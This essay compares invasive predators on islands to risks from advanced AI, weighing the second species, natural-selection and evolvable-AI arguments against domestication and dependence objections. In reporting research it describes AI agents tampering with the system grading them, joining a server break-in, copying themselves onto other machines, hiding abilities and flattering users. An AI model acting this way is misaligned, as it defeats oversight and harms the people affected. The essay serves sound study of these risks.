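*Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, an article in The Conversation by members of the team, breaks the total down by predator. Cats contributed to 63 extinctions and rodents to 75. Cats have affected 430 extinct or threatened species and rodents 420. These figures add up to more than the 738 species that Doherty and colleagues counted for all predators, so many species must have suffered from both.

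An extinction is "linked to" a predator if experts listed the predator among the causes, even if the species might have died out anyway. Estimates for cats alone also differ widely. Medina blamed cats on islands for at least 14% of bird, mammal and reptile extinctions, while the later study linked cats to 63, or about a quarter. Part of the gap is probably because only the later study covered the Australian mainland.

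The Australian cases are in dispute. Wallach and Lundgren have questioned whether foxes and cats definitely caused the extinctions that biologists blame on them. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* rejects their analysis as badly flawed and argues that several lines of evidence implicate the two predators in most of Australia's mammal extinctions. Most conservation managers agree with the rebuttal, but both sides must reconstruct events that few people watched closely.

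There is fairly strong evidence that introduced species did much of their damage to native birds by eating them. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links introduced species to the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies since 1500. Predation played a part in 117 of these losses, habitat damage in 31, disease in 29 and competition in only 6. Some birds faced more than one of these threats.

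### Comparing one island with another

In *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (2004), Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues used data from 220 islands to test whether islands with more predators lost more birds. A bird species was more likely to have disappeared from an island if more kinds of predatory mammal had become established there after European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds that lived on no other island.

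That last result fits naivety, since a species unique to one island has often been isolated for a long time. Small range cannot fully explain it, because Blackburn and colleagues counted disappearances from each island separately, so a bird did not count as worse off merely for living nowhere else. But migration between islands might also explain the result. If cats kill the local members of a widespread species, others can fly in from neighbouring islands and replace them, which cannot happen for a species found only on that island.

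In the same study, Blackburn and colleagues found no relation between the number of introduced predators and the share of an island's surviving birds that are threatened today. They suggest that the species most vulnerable to these mammals had already died out, and that the remaining birds now mainly face other threats. This is a survivorship filter, a bias that arises when researchers can study only the populations that outlived first contact. A healthy bird population living among rats today is therefore poor evidence that rats did little harm when they arrived.

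A later paper by Karels and colleagues used a different statistical method to work out the causes of island bird extinctions. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues replied in *The biogeography of avian extinctions on oceanic islands revisited* that the Karels paper did not provide the claimed new insights. The causes are hard to separate mainly because an island with many introduced mammals also tends to have more people, more ships and less forest.

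McCreless, Huff and colleagues (2016) tried to separate some of these influences in *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*. They studied 2,656 island populations of 1,257 endangered or extinct land vertebrates, on 1,024 islands. A quarter of the populations had disappeared since 1500. Their model estimated how the risk of disappearance changed with each group of introduced mammals, the island's size and rainfall, the presence of people, and the kind of animal, including whether it could fly. In validation tests, when one lost population was compared with one surviving population, the model gave the lost one the higher risk about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

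Rats, cats, pigs, and a combined group of stoats and mongooses accounted for most of the variation. More than half the islands had no human inhabitants, which makes it harder to attribute all the risk to hunting or forest clearance. On those islands, the estimated risk to flying birds, reptiles and several other groups was higher where there were rats, and the estimated risk to flightless birds was much higher where there were cats. Every group was at greater risk on inhabited islands. McCreless and colleagues could not tell how much of the added risk was due to hunting, lost habitat or pollution, because their model included only whether people lived there.

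Oddly, the model predicted that without further conservation work, 67% of the surviving populations of flying birds would disappear, but only 17% of those of flightless birds. The most exposed flightless birds may have disappeared long ago, and many of the rest may live on islands without the worst predators. That is more likely than flight being a disadvantage against cats. McCreless and colleagues note that prehistoric extinctions had already changed the communities they studied.

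Lemoine and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying birds that died out before 1500. They compared 426 extinct species with 10,165 others, accounting for similarities between related birds. Extinction was more likely among larger birds, scavengers and birds from areas that had lost many other large animals. On islands, flightless birds were also much more likely to die out. But flightlessness is an imperfect measure of physical weakness, because it evolves on islands with few ground predators, where birds should also be most naive.

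Two of the nine traits in this study were rough proxies for naivety. One was brain size relative to body size, on the assumption that birds with larger brains cope better with new dangers. The other was how closely a bird was related to species in tropical Africa and Asia, where animals have lived with humans and their ancestors for longest. Neither is among the traits that Lemoine and colleagues list as driving extinction. This is only weak evidence that naivety was unimportant, because they had brain measurements for about 4% of the extinct birds and estimated the rest from living relatives. They say naivety towards predators is relevant but difficult to measure directly.

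They also argue that the causes of extinction were similar on continents and islands, because body size and scavenging mattered in both. This argument is reasonable but limited, because naivety could have raised the death rate of all island birds without changing which of them were most at risk, and a comparison of traits would miss that. About three-quarters of the known bird extinctions in the period they studied happened on islands, although more than 80% of living bird species are found on continents.

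Other research also finds naivety alongside other factors that make island animals vulnerable. *Stable isotopes reveal the importance of seabirds and marine foods* reports that introduced rats have harmed at least 75 seabird species because the birds evolved without mammalian predators and breed slowly and cautiously. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* describes island species with little experience of mammals as the most vulnerable, but adds that they also have nowhere to escape to.

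Birds introduced to oceanic islands offer a partial check on the naivety explanation. Many come from continents with plenty of predatory mammals, yet they too are less likely to establish themselves on islands with more kinds of predatory mammal. A small founding population can evidently fail under heavy predation even if its ancestors had long lived with cats and rats.

### Islands that already had predators

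If naivety matters, islands with native rats, snakes or land crabs should have lost fewer bird species when people brought new predators. Land crabs, like rats, raid nests on the ground. The ecologist Ian Atkinson proposed a version of this idea in 1985, after noticing that the worst disasters after rats arrived had been on islands with neither native rats nor land crabs.

The comparative studies provide only indirect support. McCreless and colleagues found that rats did more harm to some groups of animals on small islands than on large ones. Larger islands are more likely to have native rodents or other ground predators, so their animals may have better defences. But larger islands also have more places to hide, and native predators may eat the rats or compete with them for food. The results don't show which of these factors explains the difference. A proper test would compare islands of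 similar size and remoteness that the same mammals had reached, some with earlier predators and some without.

The best experiment was done on a continent, Australia, with lizards as the prey. Australia has had native rats for more than a million years, and the introduced black rat closely resembles the native bush rat. In *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, Smith, Dickman and Banks (2017) tested whether black rats harm the garden skink, a small lizard, as much as introduced predators usually harm their prey. They trapped black rats on four one-hectare plots in Sydney Harbour National Park until fewer than two per hectare remained, and left about 18 per hectare on four others. After 18 months, they caught roughly half as many skinks per day on the plots where they had left the rats.

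The researchers compared the skink result with earlier predator-removal experiments. On their scale, the black rat's effect on the skinks scored 0.92. Typical scores ran from 0.40 to 0.91 for native predators and from 1.22 to 3.05 for introduced ones, so the rat had about the effect of a fairly damaging native predator. In New Zealand, where reptiles evolved without land mammals, numbers of a similar-sized skink rose 30-fold after rat control.

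One would expect this if the Australian skinks already had defences against rats, but the evidence is thin. With four plots of each kind, the difference in skink numbers narrowly missed statistical significance, and the New Zealand figure comes from a separate study of another species. Smith and colleagues also note that black rats raid the nests of tree-nesting birds in Australia. They suggest that skinks meet native rats often enough on the ground to have evolved ways of avoiding them, while black rats climb and are therefore a new danger to nests in trees.

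Guam's birds similarly had no experience with climbing snakes, though they had lived with people and their animals for thousands of years.

### Species that persisted beside rats and cats

Many island species survived the arrival of introduced mammals. The saddleback, a New Zealand forest bird, lived with Pacific rats on Little Barrier Island for centuries but disappeared after cats arrived in the late 1800s. Conservationists removed the last cats in 1980 and reintroduced saddlebacks in 1986–87. According to Drake and colleagues, the birds spread throughout the island even though the rats were still there. Cats were therefore the main cause of the bird's disappearance, if not the only one.

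Other animals on the island did not recover so easily. Lizards and the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile found only in New Zealand, showed no sign of improvement in the 20 years after the cats were gone. A giant flightless cricket may have declined further, perhaps because both rats and a growing number of insect-eating birds were eating it. Plants and some animals began to do better after conservationists eradicated the rats in 2004, though several of the reports on animals are anecdotal.

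Some species survived only because introduced predators had not reached part of their range. Tuatara and 40% of New Zealand's lizard species live largely on offshore islands without introduced predators. The Aleutian cackling goose survived on three islands that had no foxes, with fewer than 1,000 birds left. After people removed foxes from other islands and moved some geese there, the population grew to more than 35,000 without needing to evolve a new defence first.

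For species that survived alongside introduced predators, the most common advantages seem to have been a predator too weak to kill the adults, a nest or shelter it couldn't easily reach, or long experience of a similar predator. Recognising the predator was not always necessary. Gérard and colleagues found that a gecko still common in New Caledonia did not avoid the smell of cats, which had preyed on the species there since the nineteenth century.

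## The case that people face AI as island birds faced new predators

On most islands, people either were the newcomers or brought them. The best-known argument linking this history to AI instead puts people in the place of the species that a more capable newcomer pushes aside. That argument is about intelligence and has almost nothing to do with naivety. The less familiar argument from naivety draws on it and on recent work on whether AI systems could evolve.

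### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page from a group that researches the future of AI, sets out the reasoning in three steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) First, humans dominate other species, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have better cognitive abilities. When people and other animals want the same land, people generally get it. Second, if another "species" with better cognitive abilities than ours appeared, humans would lose control over the future, and the future would lose most of its value. Third, AI will become that species.

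The second step claims both that a more capable species would take control and that the future would lose its value. The second claim needs its own explanation, because such a species might take control and still treat people well. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who says people might lose the ability to create a worthwhile future if AIs did not want to obey them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell leaves the outcome open in his "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines far more intelligent than they are.

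In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom answered the objection that people could switch off a dangerous AI. He said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to stop humans but didn't, because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent agent, he argued, would be much better at this than humans are.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a shorter version in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. From the single premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, he concludes that this is scary. He calls the logic "very far from airtight" and values the argument mainly as an intuition pump, a quick picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. Given more time, he might add that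 people could not stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with human interests.

Carlsmith has two reservations. The first is that humans get to build AI, unlike the approaching aliens people sometimes compare it to. He also dislikes how much the story of conflict between species leaves out. A new kind of mind could be a fellow creature as well as a competitor, and he would like people to approach it with more curiosity and care.

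Carlsmith doesn't think care is enough, though, and illustrates why with Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell spoke often of his love for the bears and refused to put electric fences around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects AIs to be more misleading than bears, because developers train them to seem human and they may have incentives to seem more human than they are.

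Treadwell's mistake resembles level 2 naivety, where an animal responds to a predator in the wrong way. But most people know to keep away from bears, and the argument from naivety depends on a danger that almost everyone would misjudge.

### Selection for selfish AI

Neither version of the second species argument explains why AIs would come into conflict with people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) proposed that competition would produce the conflict even if nobody wanted it. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that some features carry over from one generation to the next, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and copy the designs that succeed.

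Hendrycks then argues that selection would favour "selfish" systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. An AI can have such traits without being greedy or even aware. For example, it behaves selfishly by this definition if it helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, though those people might see it only as a useful assistant.

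In one of his examples, one firm tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has all the options of the first and a few more. It may rarely use them, but when it can profit from breaking the law unnoticed, its owner gains an advantage. Rivals copy what works, so the weaker constraint spreads. On this view, a careful developer can't solve the problem alone, because less careful developers will outcompete it.

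Hendrycks also describes how people might give up their defences. At first they check an AI's work closely. After months or years without an error they stop, because checking takes time and competitors have already stopped. This resembles relaxed selection on islands, except that a company could lose the habit of checking within a year or two, while a bird population loses its defences over many generations.

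The scenario is speculative, as Hendrycks says, and it depends on what the market rewards. If customers and regulators reliably punish dishonest or dangerous systems, competition could favor honest and safe ones instead.

### Evolvable AI

Three years later, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels developed the evolutionary worry in *Evolvable AI* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argue that AI systems may soon be able to copy themselves, vary and undergo selection, which would amount to Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with livestock. In their ecosystem scenario, systems compete in an open environment, and the ones that spread best become common whether or not anyone wants them.

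Experiments with very simple programs suggest what an ecosystem could produce. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises the paper's account of Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no goal for them. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared, though none of the programs was intelligent.

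Once AI systems evolve, attempts to control them can make matters worse. If an antibiotic kills nearly all the bacteria in a patient, the survivors tend to be the ones it harms least, and they produce the next generation. Müller and colleagues expect the same with any measure that usually but not always stops AI systems from copying themselves, because the versions that evade it will multiply. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disputes much of their case but accepts this point, and he thinks AI systems reproducing on their own would probably be very hard to eliminate completely. The mechanism applies only to systems that already reproduce and pass on their differences.

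Müller and colleagues think breeders could lose control too. Thousands of years of selection have made farm animals easier to manage, partly because fatter pigs and woollier sheep are no better at escaping. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or evade their controls. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would happen about 100 times in 100 million uses.

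Their argument most relevant to islands is that harm doesn't require superior intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. Harm doesn't require intent either. When cyanobacteria began to photosynthesise, the oxygen they released made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. Müller and colleagues worry that AI could do something similar, because people and AI systems use some of the same resources. A system that copied itself efficiently could eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

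Rabies shows that a simple organism can exploit a complex one, but it is a poor example of naivety because the virus evolved in mammals and closely fits their nervous systems. An AI would need a similar fit with people. Training on human writing might provide it, and Müller and colleagues suggest that current language models can already exploit people's desire for affection and attention.

News coverage linked AI to introduced predators more explicitly than the researchers did. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts the comparison in quotation marks, but the article attributes the words to nobody. They don't appear in the paper's abstract, the institute's announcement or the researchers' reply to Boudry, so they are probably the headline writer's. The researchers themselves mostly draw comparisons with bacteria, pests, viruses and farm animals.

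It is uncertain how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that people still maintained the systems. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cited Pan and colleagues (2025) and Air and colleagues (2026) as evidence that AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting and broken into other machines to do so. They said this copying was not yet a result of evolution but could allow evolution to begin. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the two scenarios useful but point out that regulators have no measurable threshold for deciding when a system is evolvable enough to need special controls.

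### The argument from naivety

People have compared humanity to extinct island birds for some time. Danaylov (2013), in *Humanity is Dead as the Dodo*, imagined a future history in which *Homo sapiens* flourished on a small planet and then died out, as the dodo did on Mauritius. His point was that species go extinct all the time. An argument from naivety needs to say what people would fail to notice or resist, and why. No single author seems to have published the whole of it, but one can reconstruct it in five steps:

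1. Defences work best against the kinds of danger that shaped them.
2. Other people, animals and disease shaped human defences.
3. Advanced AI is a new archetype, different enough from all of these that human defences may not work against it.
4. Surviving earlier dangers is therefore little evidence that people would survive this one.
5. The first serious encounter may do too much damage for people to learn from it and try again.

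The argument starts from the biology of predator archetypes. Applying it to people and AI is mostly a reconstruction, although some writers on AI come close to making the same argument. Müller and colleagues list human weaknesses that arise when an evolved response meets something new. An appetite for sugar presumably helped when sweet food was scarce, but people bred sugar beet to contain more sugar. Their remark about affection and language models follows the same pattern. People can usually learn something about a stranger's intentions from the stranger's warmth, fluency and attentiveness, but a developer can train an AI to show all of these whatever else it does.

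Carlsmith comes closest to calling AI a new archetype, though he doesn't use the biologists' term. He predicts that even people who feel sure they understand minds will eventually find that AIs are neither spreadsheets nor bears nor humans. If AI fit a familiar archetype, people would at least know which defence to try. They test machines for faults, fence out bears and hold dishonest people to contracts. An AI could have some features of all three, so that each defence seemed reasonable but none worked well enough.

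The three levels of naivety make the comparison more specific. At level 1, people would not see a dangerous AI as dangerous, perhaps because it kept doing useful work. At level 2, they would see the danger but respond as they would to a person, for instance by trusting a promise. At level 3, they would respond correctly, by trying to shut the system down, but too late or too weakly. Hendrycks describes how that might happen if an AI made itself so essential to power grids, financial systems or people's personal lives that switching it off would be very disruptive. Only the first two levels involve a mistake about what AI is. Someone could understand a dangerous AI perfectly and still be naive at level 3, just as a kākāpō could recognise a stoat and still fail to escape it.

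### Why past success may mean little

A version of the fourth step appears in a reply to *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post by kpurens on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter notes that perhaps a dozen species of large-brained, upright apes have lived over the past several million years and that only ours remains. The commenter says people like to imagine that this success will continue, but that they will more likely go extinct like the others if AI becomes their ecological competitor. The commenter also blames our own lineage for all those extinctions, which no one can show, but the warning about past success doesn't depend on that claim.

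Bayes' rule makes the warning more exact. A record of survival multiplies the odds that people are well defended against AI by this ratio:

P(record | well defended against AI) ÷ P(record | poorly defended against AI)

If earlier dangers never tested the defences that matter against AI, people would be equally likely to have their present record whether or not they had those defences. The ratio would then be 1, and the record would not change the odds. Guam's remaining forest birds had survived typhoons, a world war and thousands of years alongside people, and they would have had that record whether or not they could cope with a climbing snake. There is also a survivorship filter, since every species alive today, including those about to disappear, has survived everything that has happened to it so far.

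The ratio is above 1 if the abilities that helped people through earlier dangers would also help against AI. Learning, planning and cooperation are obvious candidates. They are far more general than a bird's habit of freezing when a hawk flies over, and people have used them against dangers their ancestors never faced. Anyone who thinks the human record is no evidence has to explain why these abilities would fail against AI. Bostrom would answer that a superintelligent agent plans better than people do, but that returns to the argument from superior intelligence.

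The same forum post has the closest thing in this debate to published evidence that shared history matters. Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans, lost few of them compared with other continents. The post concludes that people can reduce the danger by evolving with AI as it develops. But African animals had a very long time to adjust while human hunters slowly improved. If AI improves in a matter of years, people will be more like the animals that suddenly met skilled hunters. Africa may also look safer than it was, because its most vulnerable species could have died out earlier.

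### Whether there would be a second chance

Some prey populations recover because heritable defences spread before the last animals die, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. This takes generations, and a human generation lasts decades. Hendrycks imagines AI systems passing through millions or billions of generations in one human lifetime. Müller and colleagues add that AI systems could pass on what they learn and redesign themselves, without waiting for useful mutations. Even if AI changes far more slowly, people won't evolve defences in time. They would have to learn them from a warning that they survive and understand.

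Hendrycks says society should plan before such a warning, because reacting afterward may be too late, and he expects power to be hard to take back once AIs control important parts of the world. Müller and colleagues also urge early action, citing the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Neither argument shows that the first disaster would be final. Hendrycks's example is COVID-19, which killed many people who might have lived with better preparation, but humanity survived and could learn from it. For the first disaster to be final, something more would have to happen, such as an AI hiding its abilities until nobody could stop it.

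The birds on Guam failed to recognise the snake as the danger, and for years trained biologists did too. The biologists reasoned sensibly from past cases, but none of those cases resembled this one. They could still rescue two of the bird species because they were not the snake's prey themselves. If people misjudged AI in the same way, there would be no unthreatened group to rescue them.

### What naivety adds to the argument from intelligence

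The second species argument depends on the claim that intelligence explains dominance, and AI Impacts lists some reasons to doubt that. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any clear sense. Calculators are better than any human at sums, but they don't dominate us. Human power may also come less from individual intelligence than from culture, which lets people store and share what they learn.

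The elephants and the calculator do little to weaken the argument from naivety, because it doesn't assume that the more intelligent side wins. A Mariana crow is surely cleverer than a brown tree snake, yet the snakes emptied the forest of birds by climbing to nests and roosts at night. An AI might likewise be worse than people at most things and still be dangerous, if it was good at the few things that people couldn't defend against. The danger could then come before AGI. Müller and colleagues regard AGI as an arbitrary threshold and suggest that the point at which AI can keep evolving greater complexity may matter more.

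Guam supports this idea only in a broad sense. It shows that a newcomer can be disastrous when the incumbents' defences don't match its abilities, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. It doesn't show that failing to recognise the newcomer was the main problem, since exposed nests and abundant lizards mattered too. A supporter of the AI comparison should therefore consider all three levels of naivety, along with anything that lets a newcomer multiply while its victims decline.

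A mismatch isn't dangerous by itself either, since many introduced predators fail to establish themselves. The argument from naivety also needs a reason to expect AI to spread and harm people. One reason, from Hendrycks and from Müller and colleagues, is that selection favors systems that copy themselves and take resources. Another, from the second species argument, is the prospect of AIs with their own goals and the ability to pursue them. Naivety would make either danger worse, because people would notice it later and resist it less effectively.

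Different evidence would also weaken each argument. If AI stopped improving short of human ability, the second species argument would no longer apply, but people might still be naive about systems that manipulated them or copied themselves. If people proved good at recognising and containing unfamiliar dangers, the argument from naivety would be much weaker, but the second species argument would still apply if a more intelligent AI could defeat even well-prepared people.

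## The case that the comparison misleads

Critics of the comparison often begin by noting that the brown tree snake comes from a long line of predators, while no AI system has such a history. They also argue that AI cannot keep itself running without people, that unequal species can live together, and that people decide which AI systems to build.

### People breed AI systems as they breed dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks's claim that competition will favour selfish AIs. They accept that AI systems meet Hendrycks's three conditions for natural selection. But they argue that these are minimum conditions, and that a population can meet them while evolving very differently from wild animals.

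In a typical wild population, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them only slightly, whereas AI developers can replace a whole design at once. They also copy good ideas from rivals, so a new system can draw on several lineages. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich think that the more intelligent planning directs evolution, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce.

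Boudry and Friederich mainly compare AI development with domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that dog breeders select hard against aggression towards people. Owners usually put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals, but only because breeders wanted them to be. On this view, AI developers will get docile and obedient systems because that is what they want. Boudry and Friederich also deny that fierce competition between companies amounts to blind selection, and compare the AI industry with aviation and nuclear power.

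*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that nothing in the way people select AI would give it a desire for control. If anything, selection for usefulness makes AI flatter and agree with its users. This sycophancy is a different danger, according to the paper, because a chatbot that confirms a disturbed person's beliefs can make those beliefs more extreme. The paper says this has already contributed to psychosis and suicide.

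Boudry and Friederich qualify their argument by agreeing with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if superintelligent AIs went feral, reproducing without human supervision. They also leave aside instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, whether or not it evolved. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry says that argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He may be right, but the domestication argument doesn't settle whether instrumental convergence holds.

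### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues reply that breeding cows for milk doesn't help them escape, but breeding AI for intelligence might. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Boudry's commentary on their paper in July 2026. According to Müller and colleagues, he accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called their view of how close it is "overstated".

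In his essays, Boudry points out that programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that the programs now far surpass grandmasters without being any harder to control. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says people confuse an animal's goals, which are lasting drives tied to its own survival, with a program's goal, which is a narrow target that someone has set. Some complain that developers can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and he replies that dog breeders judged their dogs the same way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

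The chess example is weaker than it looks because a chess program can only choose moves, while skill at writing software and finding security flaws can help a system get around the restrictions on it. Boudry would reply that ability doesn't imply motive, but a system doesn't need a lasting wish to escape if breaking a restriction helps with its assigned task. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Lo and Zhao, 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*). OpenAI had trained these agents and was running the test, so they behaved this way without having evolved in the wild.

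Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls the breeding. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify the model. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders produced medieval crops and dogs, and that breeders' differing tastes make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. If criminals breed AI for attacks, or companies breed it to be addictive, he blames human intentions, as with cigarettes. That is a fair point about causes, but the AI would still harm people.

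Even a well-meaning breeder can get unexpected results. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 AI agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's.

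In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a small piece of text) they produced. Their token use fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The model does sums better when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. In a third group, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy didn't fall, so altering the instructions does not by itself explain the drop.

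The agents never learned the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. The experiment resembles breeding, because the researchers chose what to reward and still lost something a customer would want. It doesn't show that selection for intelligence produces a desire for power. The link between showing working and accuracy was already well known, and anyone who checked the sums would have noticed the problem.

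People may also lose only part of the breeder's role. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a case in which people decide what counts as success but the programs determine what their successors are like. A dog breeder chooses which parents to mate and which puppies to keep, while people in this model make only the second choice.

### What feral cats show

Cats are a good test of the domestication argument, because people keep them as pets and they still became one of the worst predators on islands. Boudry has an answer, because he defines domestication as control over reproduction. By that standard, Human Progress describes house cats as only partly domesticated, since most roam freely and choose their own mates. Cats living wild on an island are feral, the condition in which Boudry and Friederich expect trouble.

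Feral cats fit the theory, but they also show how easily its condition can be met. On Stephens Island, one pregnant cat going wild may have been enough to start the colony. The cats needed neither a desire to dominate wrens nor generations of selection to become dangerous. People had valued cats for catching mice, and the same skill made them deadly to birds. An escaped AI might likewise do harm with abilities its developers wanted.

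Cats inherited their hunting from wild ancestors, which AI does not have. A commenter on Boudry's essay argued that an AI bred for docility would probably stay fairly docile after escaping, much as feral dogs are more likely to lick people than bite them. Boudry makes a similar point about the virus that causes COVID-19, whose lineage had evolved in wild hosts for a very long time before it infected people. Müller and colleagues accept the difference in ancestry and say that AI may be only at the first steps.

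The human writing in an AI's training data is probably the closest thing it has to a wild ancestry. Boudry himself says that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from people, "with all our foibles and inner demons". He regards this as imitation without self-interest. Whether an AI has self-interest matters for predicting its long-term behavior, but its deception could harm someone either way.

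Cats also posed little danger to the people who bred them, which partly supports Boudry and Friederich. Cat owners had good reason to avoid animals that were dangerous to them, and even a feral cat doesn't hunt people. If AI threatened its own developers, they would have the same reason to select against the threat. But nobody selected cats for being safe around flightless birds, because the birds' deaths did the owners little harm. A company may likewise select against faults that harm its customers while giving less attention to those that harm everyone else.

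Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He compares it to a computer virus. A new virus may spread for a while, but defenders catch up long before it infects every computer, and decades of viruses have caused no real catastrophe. He would use docile AIs to hunt the feral ones, whereas the birds had no cats to protect them from other cats.

### AI needs people to keep it running

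Four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, raised a different objection in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. They were responding to a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

They say one species wipes out another in one of three ways: it competes for the same resources, hunts or over-consumes the other, or changes the climate or habitat until the other can't survive. They argue that none of these applies to AI. People supply AI with its energy, materials and chips, so the two don't compete. AI cannot physically hunt people. Its effect on the climate depends on how much computing people choose to build and how they power it.

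A superintelligent AI might find people unnecessary if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, construction and repair that it needed. Until then, Richards and colleagues argue, it would have good reason to keep people alive, as people have good reason to keep the plants that make oxygen. They expect full automation to take a long time, partly because robots improve more slowly than software. Each major step towards it, and any decision to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction, would be a checkpoint at which people could intervene.

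Richards and colleagues' list covers most of what happened on islands, though introduced disease fits only if a parasite counts as over-consuming its host. Their argument that AI depends on humans is more important, and islands show both its strength and its limits. Brown tree snakes could keep killing Guam's birds because they could live on lizards. Full automation would similarly let AI survive without humans, and Richards and colleagues are right that AI had no such alternative.

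But a predator can destroy a species it depends on. The Aleutian foxes wiped out the nesting birds they lived on and then starved. Foxes can't foresee that, whereas Richards and colleagues presume that a superintelligence would. Their argument is therefore weaker for a system with poor foresight, and for many competing systems, each of which gains by taking more even if all of them lose in the end.

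The essay describes AI as it was in 2023 and includes GPT-4 among its examples of leading models. Since then, AI has become better at getting computing resources that nobody gave it. Signs of this include the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the experiments Müller and colleagues cite, in which AI systems copied themselves onto other machines. This ability weakens the claim that people provide everything AI uses. The physical side of the argument has held up better, because people still build, power and repair the computers that an AI might take over. Lo and Zhao, writing in 2026, still assume that people do much of the work of restoring AI systems after a failure.

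An AI might also persuade people to do the physical work for it. Richards and colleagues consider this and recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation, as they learn to recognise fraudulent emails. But people may not need persuading, since companies already build data centres for profit, and the need for human labour works as a checkpoint only if people are willing to stop the work.

### Cats, rats and the missing nonhuman example

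Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. They grant that humans have done this, but they are "unaware of any nonhuman example" of this. They say less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones, and give the example of plants in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago. As plants diversified, they changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause a mass extinction.

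Island cats and rats appear to provide several nonhuman examples of a more intelligent species wiping out a less intelligent one. A colony of cats probably killed the last Stephens Island wrens, and a cat is probably more intelligent than a wren, although it is hard to compare animals that live so differently. Yet people brought the cats there, and on many other islands people also hunted and cleared the forest. Cats and rats therefore count as nonhuman examples only if the term includes cases where another species did the killing but people played some part.

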